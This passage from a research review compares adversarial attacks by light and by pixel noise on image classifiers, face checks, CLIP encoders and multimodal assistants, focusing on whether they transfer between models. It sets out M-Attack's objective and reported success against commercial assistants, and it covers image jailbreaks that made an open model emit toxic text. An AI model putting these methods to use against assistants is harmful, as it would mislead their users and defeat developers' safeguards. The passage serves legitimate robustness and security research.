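| TPA patch | 24.7% | 31.5% |
| DAPatch | 73.7% | 36.5% |
| RFLA, triangle | 97.2% | 37.9% |
| RFLA, rectangle | 98.9% | 48.1% |
| RFLA, hexagon | 99.5% | 50.7% |

A triangle of light transferred about as often as the better patch, and larger shapes transferred more often. But DAPatch beat every shape on VGG-16, with 52.5% against 45.0% for the best shape.

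But the attacks did not cover equal areas, so the lead over patches may come from area and not from light. RFLA draws its shapes inside a circle that can be as wide as the image. By geometry, its triangle can cover up to a quarter of the image, its rectangle up to half and its hexagon up to 65%, and their transfer rates rise in the same order. Transfer seems to rise with the size of the change, as it did with ALA's lightness curves. All these rates are also far below the 86.7% and 96.5% that MEF and OPS averaged in the pixel benchmark, although the source and unseen networks were different.

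For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to compute rectangles of light for six images, then printed the images and reflected light onto the prints. They used eight colours, giving 48 photographs in sunlight and 48 with a flashlight. They then tested the photographs on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which they had not used to compute the rectangles.

The success rate was 81.25% in sunlight (39 of 48 photographs) and 87.5% with the flashlight (42 of 48), and both rates were the same for all three networks. Wang and colleagues report that the six prints were classified correctly without the light, so the unseen networks fail because of the light and not because the pictures are printed. This makes the test more convincing than AdvCL's.

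It is less clear that the other networks fail because of anything computed on ResNet-50. Three different networks made the same number of errors, probably on the same photographs, which suggests that the light hid something they all needed. Wang and colleagues found that their shapes work best over the parts of the image that the classifier relies on most, so a bright rectangle may act much like an object blocking the view. In a separate test on digital images, a random search for a white triangle fooled the attacked networks on 81.5% of images, compared with 95.1% for the full search.

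A randomly placed rectangle of the same size and brightness would have been a useful control for the photographs. The result is also quite uncertain because it rests on only six underlying images. Wang and colleagues photographed neither patches nor pixel noise, so the physical test can't show whether light transfers better than either.

### Random colours on two commercial systems

Cao and colleagues tried coloured light on face checks from two companies, whose models they couldn't access. Limited access ruled out a search, so they took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours, angles and distances. One system accepted 10.6% of the photographs as live faces, and the other accepted 3.2%.

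These rates measure the effect of random light rather than transfer, because the colours didn't come from a source model. They are a useful lower bound, but there is no matching rate for colours optimised on CDCN++. The companies' systems also rejected many images for other reasons, such as unusual lighting, before they reached the face check.

Slight evidence suggests that different models share a weakness to certain colours. The most effective colour against CDCN++ had a similar hue to the most effective one in Hu and Shi's tests on ResNet-50, although the two models are built for quite different tasks. Cao and colleagues mention a similar finding from another attack on ResNet-50, but they did not study transfer between models.

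### Projected patterns and moving cameras

A projector gives an attacker far more control than a single lamp, because each of its pixels can have a different colour. If many separate controls make an attack overfit to its source model, detailed projections should transfer poorly even though they are made of light. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, report this problem with earlier projector attacks, which often fail on a classifier other than the one that guided them. (They are not the Li and colleagues who evaluated transfer attacks.)

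CAPAA adds up the losses of several classifiers, as an ensemble pixel attack does. It can't trace gradients through a real projector and camera, so it trains a neural network to predict what the camera will see. It also concentrates the changes in light where the classifiers' responses are strongest.

Li and colleagues tested CAPAA in ten scenes, with seven camera positions or zoom settings and three classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3). It succeeded more often than earlier projector attacks and was less visible. They count an attack as a success only if the change in colour stays below a set visibility limit, which is a fairer measure than the other physical studies use. But CAPAA also used these three classifiers to guide the projection, so its success on them does not show that it transfers to unseen models.

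Camera position also matters. Li and colleagues note that even small camera movements can greatly weaken a projection's effect, partly because the pattern may disappear from view. AdvColor uses even light with no pattern, but it was still sensitive to angle. Three preselected colours fooled CDCN++ on 77% to 95% of photographs when the lamp was to one side and the camera straight ahead, but on only 42% to 60% when those positions were swapped. The scenes rendered by Liu and colleagues probably understate this sensitivity because their surfaces are perfectly diffuse.

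*VIPA* (2026) combines the loss over many views while computing the projection, then tests the real projection from 20 randomly chosen viewpoints. This should make the projection less dependent on one camera position, but changing the viewpoint can't show whether it also depends less on one classifier.

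## Whether the findings hold for transformers and vision-language models

Most of the lighting results so far come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which has a little over a million labelled photographs. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 14 to 32 pixels wide, and compare every patch with every other. Some are also trained on far more data. ViT-g-14, an encoder used in one of the attacks below, was trained on about two billion captioned images.

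A training set of billions of photographs probably includes most objects in dim, harsh and coloured light. If transfer depends on shared cues, changes of light should therefore fool models trained on such a set less often. However, many systems reuse the same few image encoders, so an error found on one encoder may recur in every system that uses it.

A change of architecture alone doesn't stop transfer. The pixel attack OPS, computed on ResNet-50, fooled a vision transformer on 90.6% of images. Smooth changes can also transfer. When Shaar and colleagues ran their latent attack on VGG-16, an old network, it fooled four transformers on 97.2% of images on average, compared with 63.8% for the best of the other attacks they tried. But their attack can adjust a whole coded image, so the result doesn't show how well changes of light alone transfer.

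### Misclassification, wrong captions and jailbreaks

CLIP, the best-known family of vision-language models, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder produces an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a photograph and its caption similar. To classify an image x, CLIP computes its similarity zₖ to the text of each possible label k, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

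p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The label with the highest probability wins, so misclassification means the same as it does for an ordinary classifier.

Multimodal assistants such as LLaVA pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which writes captions and answers questions. Because a caption has no single correct wording, researchers score it with a formula or ask another model to judge it, and their results depend on how they score it.

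A jailbreak makes an assistant produce text that its developer trained it to refuse, but the assistant may still recognise everything in the picture. A 50% misclassification rate, a 50% fall in caption scores and a 50% jailbreak rate therefore measure different effects, and we can't rank attacks by comparing them.

### LightD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, attacked models that write captions and answer questions about photographs. Their attack, LightD, works as follows:

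1. GPT-4o looks at the photograph and picks two colours and a direction. A program turns these into a lighting image, which fades from one colour to the other.
2. IC-Light, a pretrained relighting network built on a diffusion model, relights the photograph to match the lighting image.
3. The attack follows the gradient to adjust the colours and the balance between them, and then to adjust the pixels of the lighting image itself. In the second part, it averages each gradient over five resized copies of the lighting image.

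The attack relights a photograph to raise the captioning model's loss while keeping the photograph's CLIP embedding close to the original's. Yang and colleagues compared it with six attacks that change colour, lightness or detail. The table shows how far four of the seven attacks lowered CIDEr, a score for how well a caption matches human-written ones. The test used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset.

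| Attack | CLIPCap | BLIP | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALA (lightness) | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| ColorFool (colour) | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| EdgeFool (fine detail) | 82% | 54% | 32% |
| LightD | 81% | 63% | 39% |

These results don't measure transfer, because LightD took its gradients from the same model it attacked. The study also has no attack with a pixel-norm limit, so there is no ε to compare.

The full ALA attack fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images, but Yang and colleagues' adapted version lowered BLIP's caption score by only 8%, even with access to the model. Captioning models may resist lightness curves better than classifiers do. However, a caption score can stay high after a small mistake, and the adapted attack was designed to keep the image's CLIP embedding close to the original's, which may have weakened it.

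Most of LightD's effect came from adjusting the pixels of the lighting image, the part of the attack with the most freedom. On BLIP2, this alone lowered CIDEr by 0.46, while adjusting only the colours and their balance lowered it by 0.19. Doing both lowered it by 0.52. The flexible versions of the vignetting and exposure attacks also did much better than the smooth ones.

The evidence that the images look natural is weak. Yang and colleagues measured naturalness only with NIQE, where lower scores are better. The relit versions scored better than the originals on the photographs for CLIPCap (8.65 against 9.53) but much worse on those for BLIP (9.78 against 5.79). They also asked GPT-4o for lighting that would "effectively obscure the details in the image". If the lighting does that, a person might write a worse caption too.

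### The Illumination Transformation Attack

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, came closer to testing transfer. Their Illumination Transformation Attack, or ITA, adds three imaginary lamps to a photograph. A lamp with centre c, intensity I and radius r gives point z the light

F(z) = I · exp(−‖z − c‖² / 2r²)

Each of the three lamps has two position coordinates, an intensity and a radius r, so the attack controls only 12 numbers. Each lamp's light falls to 61% of its peak at distance r and to 14% at 2r. IC-Light then relights the photograph to match the lamps' combined light.

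ITA searches for lighting settings without using gradients. In each of up to 200 rounds, it draws 20 settings at random, checks how far each lowers CLIP's probability for the correct label, and shifts the next draw towards the settings that worked best. It penalises a high LPIPS and lamps that sit too close together.

Liu and colleagues attacked four CLIP models, all with transformer image encoders, using 300 COCO photographs and 80 possible labels. They also tested random lamps. The last column shows the fall in accuracy under random lamps as a share of the fall under the lamps ITA found.

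| CLIP model | Original | Random lamps | ITA | Share of the fall due to random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |

Large training sets haven't made these models immune to unusual light. Random lamps alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP by 26 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from IC-Light, which redraws the photograph and could damage it even if the light stayed the same.

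ITA may also try 4,000 settings per photograph. Without a control that tries as many settings at random, we can't tell whether its search finds weaknesses that random trials would miss.

Liu and colleagues measured each of these accuracies on the model that ITA searched against to make the images. They could have tested transfer by running each of the four CLIP models on the images made for the other three, but they don't report those results.

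The ITA paper tests its relit photographs on six multimodal assistants and calls this a transfer attack. Images made using OpenAI's CLIP went to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2. Images made using EVA-CLIP went to another version of BLIP-2 and to InstructBLIP. The pairings appear to match each assistant's image encoder. If so, ITA had already searched against that encoder or a close relative of it. That would make this an easy test, because sharing a backbone raised transfer considerably among deepfake detectors.

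GPT-4 scored the captions for consistency with the image and the answers for correctness. The table gives averages over the six assistants, calculated from the study's results.

| Task | Original | Random lamps | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 74.6 | 68.4 | 60.9 |
| Answers to questions | 60.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

Random lamps caused 45% of the fall in caption scores and 42% of the fall in answer scores. The rest of the fall probably shows that an encoder's errors carry over into the assistant's text. It doesn't show that lighting chosen to fool one encoder would also fool an assistant that uses a different encoder.

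Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the naturalness of images on a four-point scale. The original photographs scored 3.65, those with random lamps between 2.24 and 2.56, and ITA's images between 2.11 and 2.17. GPT-4o rated ITA's images clearly less natural than the originals, even though Fazlija and colleagues found that it scored another attack based on a diffusion model too highly. Liu and colleagues compared ITA with a shadow attack and with Hsiao and colleagues' circle-of-light attack, but not with pixel noise.

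### A coloured triangle

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated ITA's tests with a half-transparent triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm tries 50 triangles at a time, combines and varies the best ones, and stops when CLIP gives a wrong label or after 200 rounds.

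The triangle lowered scores more than ITA on every model. It cut accuracy to 29% on OpenCLIP, 23% on Meta-CLIP, 36% on EVA-CLIP and 11% on OpenAI's CLIP. The six assistants' average score fell to 52.9 for captions and 14.0 for answers. Encoders and assistants were paired as in the ITA tests, so these tests don't measure transfer to an unrelated encoder either. The study includes no pixel noise or randomly placed triangles.

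Geometrically, the triangle can cover at most about 5% of the image, so its size doesn't explain the damage. In RFLA, the reflected-light attack on ordinary classifiers, a triangle could cover up to a quarter. A better explanation may be that the models identify the triangle as an object. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model described a swan as a kite, CLIP labelled a bed as a kite, and a tyre was identified as a pink umbrella. A coloured triangle looks rather like a kite, and "kite" is one of the 80 labels. These mistakes resemble the effect of a sticker more than that of changed lighting.

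Zhao and colleagues also recreated the triangles with a flashlight, a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper cutout, and filmed the objects with a phone on a tripod. Some CLIP models misclassified many of the video frames. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest to fool with edited images but among the harder ones to fool on video. Several assistants also gave wrong answers, such as calling a backpack a vase, but Zhao and colleagues give these as examples, without a success rate.

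### Pixel noise on commercial assistants

Pixel attacks have been tested under harder conditions, on commercial assistants whose image encoders the attackers didn't know. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which tries to make an assistant describe one picture as if it were another. The attack is targeted, so a wrong description counts as a success only if it matches the other picture.

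M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders as source models. If xₜ is the target picture and fⱼ is one of the encoders, the attack tries to

maximise over δ: the mean over j of cos[fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop′(xₜ))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and compares its embedding with that of a crop from the target picture. It then makes an I-FGSM update that brings the two embeddings closer on all three encoders. Successive crops overlap, so the central part of the image has to resemble the target in many different views.

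Matching the whole image to the whole target brought the embeddings closest together but succeeded least often against the commercial assistants. This is the same overfitting problem that I-FGSM has on ordinary classifiers. When Li and colleagues replaced the crops with other random alterations, rotation and shifting worked fairly well, but random colour changes did much worse. Varying the colours during the computation therefore doesn't replace varying which part of the image the encoder sees.

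The table gives success rates, published in March 2025, for attacks on 100 images. Each assistant described both the altered image and the target picture, and an attack counted as a success if the two descriptions scored above 0.3 on an automatic measure of similarity.

| Assistant | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
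| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

At the largest budget, M-Attack also succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4.5, 94% for o1, 81% for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning gave little protection, perhaps because it happens in text, after the image encoder has encoded the picture incorrectly.

The similarity rule is lenient, so the 95% rate mostly means that the description resembled the target picture in some respects. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with several keywords and counted how many appeared in the assistant's description. At 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half of the keywords for 54% of images and all of them for only 13%.

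But ordinary errors can't explain much of this success. AttackVLM, an earlier attack that matches whole images, produced at least a quarter of the keywords on only 4% to 9% of images, regardless of its budget. That is probably close to the rate of accidental matches. M-Attack reached 82% on GPT-4o by the same measure. For the lighting attacks, by contrast, any error counts as a success, and random lamps alone caused over 40% of ITA's effect on the assistants.

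M-Attack's noise was also typically smaller than its limit. Its root-mean-square change was about 9 steps out of 255, against 13 for AnyAttack, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. AnyAttack succeeded on 42% of images for GPT-4o.

M-Attack and the three lighting attacks compute a new change for each photograph. Jalwana and colleagues studied universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any photograph. The equivalent for light would be one lamp setting that makes a CLIP encoder fail on many scenes. This would be much easier to use in a real room, but none of the three lighting studies tried it.

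### Successors to M-Attack and models released in 2026

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack is inefficient because, on a transformer, the gradients from two successive crops are almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlap. With the target fixed and only the source crop changing, the cosine between the gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of the total area they covered.

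When the crops overlapped heavily, ResNet-50's gradients stayed much more consistent than the transformer's. The proposed explanation is that the transformer divides each image into patches. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each patch, and this alters how the transformer relates the patches to one another.

M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from K crops at every step. It treats each gradient as a shared direction plus an error specific to that crop. If σ² is the variance of one gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the errors, the variance of the average is at most

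σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops, the variance falls to a tenth if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to about a fifth if their correlation is 0.1. In practice, the changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from nearly zero to about 0.2. M-Attack-V2 also adds momentum, matches the image to several pictures similar to the target, and uses source encoders with different patch sizes.

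The patch effect might give changes of light an advantage over pixel noise on transformers. A broad change of light covers many patches at once, so the exact position of the patch grid should matter less than it does for fine noise. This is only an inference, because the researchers measured pixel gradients and did not project them onto changes of light.

The reported success rates include models from September 2026, although the paper dates from February, so a later revision must have added them.

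| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 60% | 61% |

Newer models are not always harder to fool. The original attack did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4.5 (40% versus 95%), but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (85% versus 37%). These comparisons are rough because the two papers may have used different settings, but the results show that noise computed on open CLIP encoders still transfers to some of the strongest current assistants.

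*One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) argues that earlier attacks still overfit because they match only the output of the source encoder's final layer. This suggests that pixel attacks on assistants could be improved.

None of the three lighting studies tested a commercial assistant. The newest model they attacked is LLaVA-1.6, from 2024, even though the triangle study appeared in April 2026. There is therefore good evidence that pixel noise transfers to current assistants, but no comparable evidence for light. An obvious next test would be to take the images that ITA or the triangle attack made on one CLIP encoder and give them to the assistants that M-Attack-V2 fooled, with random light as a control.

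### Jailbreaks transfer much less easily

Pixel noise can also jailbreak an assistant if the attacker has its weights. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) traced gradients from the text output of several open models back to the image pixels. The resulting images made MiniGPT-4 produce the chosen toxic text in every attempt. The attack was not restricted to small changes, but the changes it needed turned out to be small.

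Images that jailbreak one vision-language model have proved difficult to transfer to others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models with different image encoders, language models and training data. The researchers looked for universal jailbreak images, each of which works with many different harmful requests, and found almost no broad transfer between models.

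The exceptions were models that had started from identical weights. A jailbreak partly transferred between such models when one had trained on extra data or for longer on the same data. It didn't transfer between models trained in one stage and those trained in two. The researchers conclude that how an assistant feeds the image encoder's output into its language model strongly affects whether a jailbreak transfers.

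This is compatible with M-Attack's success. An attacker can change a description just by making the encoder mistake one picture for another, and separately trained encoders seem to share much of what they represent. A jailbreak also has to push the language model towards text it would normally refuse to write, and two assistants can respond differently to the same encoder output.

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports more success. Its jailbreaks transferred to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was used to make them. The researchers attribute this to weaknesses that many assistants share, including in their image encoders. But the attack combines adversarial images with a separate method for improving transfer, so its success doesn't show that an image alone would be enough, and it doesn't contradict the earlier failures.

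The 2024 study suggests that its image jailbreaks may have failed to transfer because the attack had so many degrees of freedom that it overfitted to the source model. Supporters of light attacks make the same argument about pixel noise. If they are right, a jailbreak controlled by a few lighting parameters should transfer better. But 12 parameters may be too few to steer a language model towards particular text at all, and the three lighting studies tested only labels, captions and answers.
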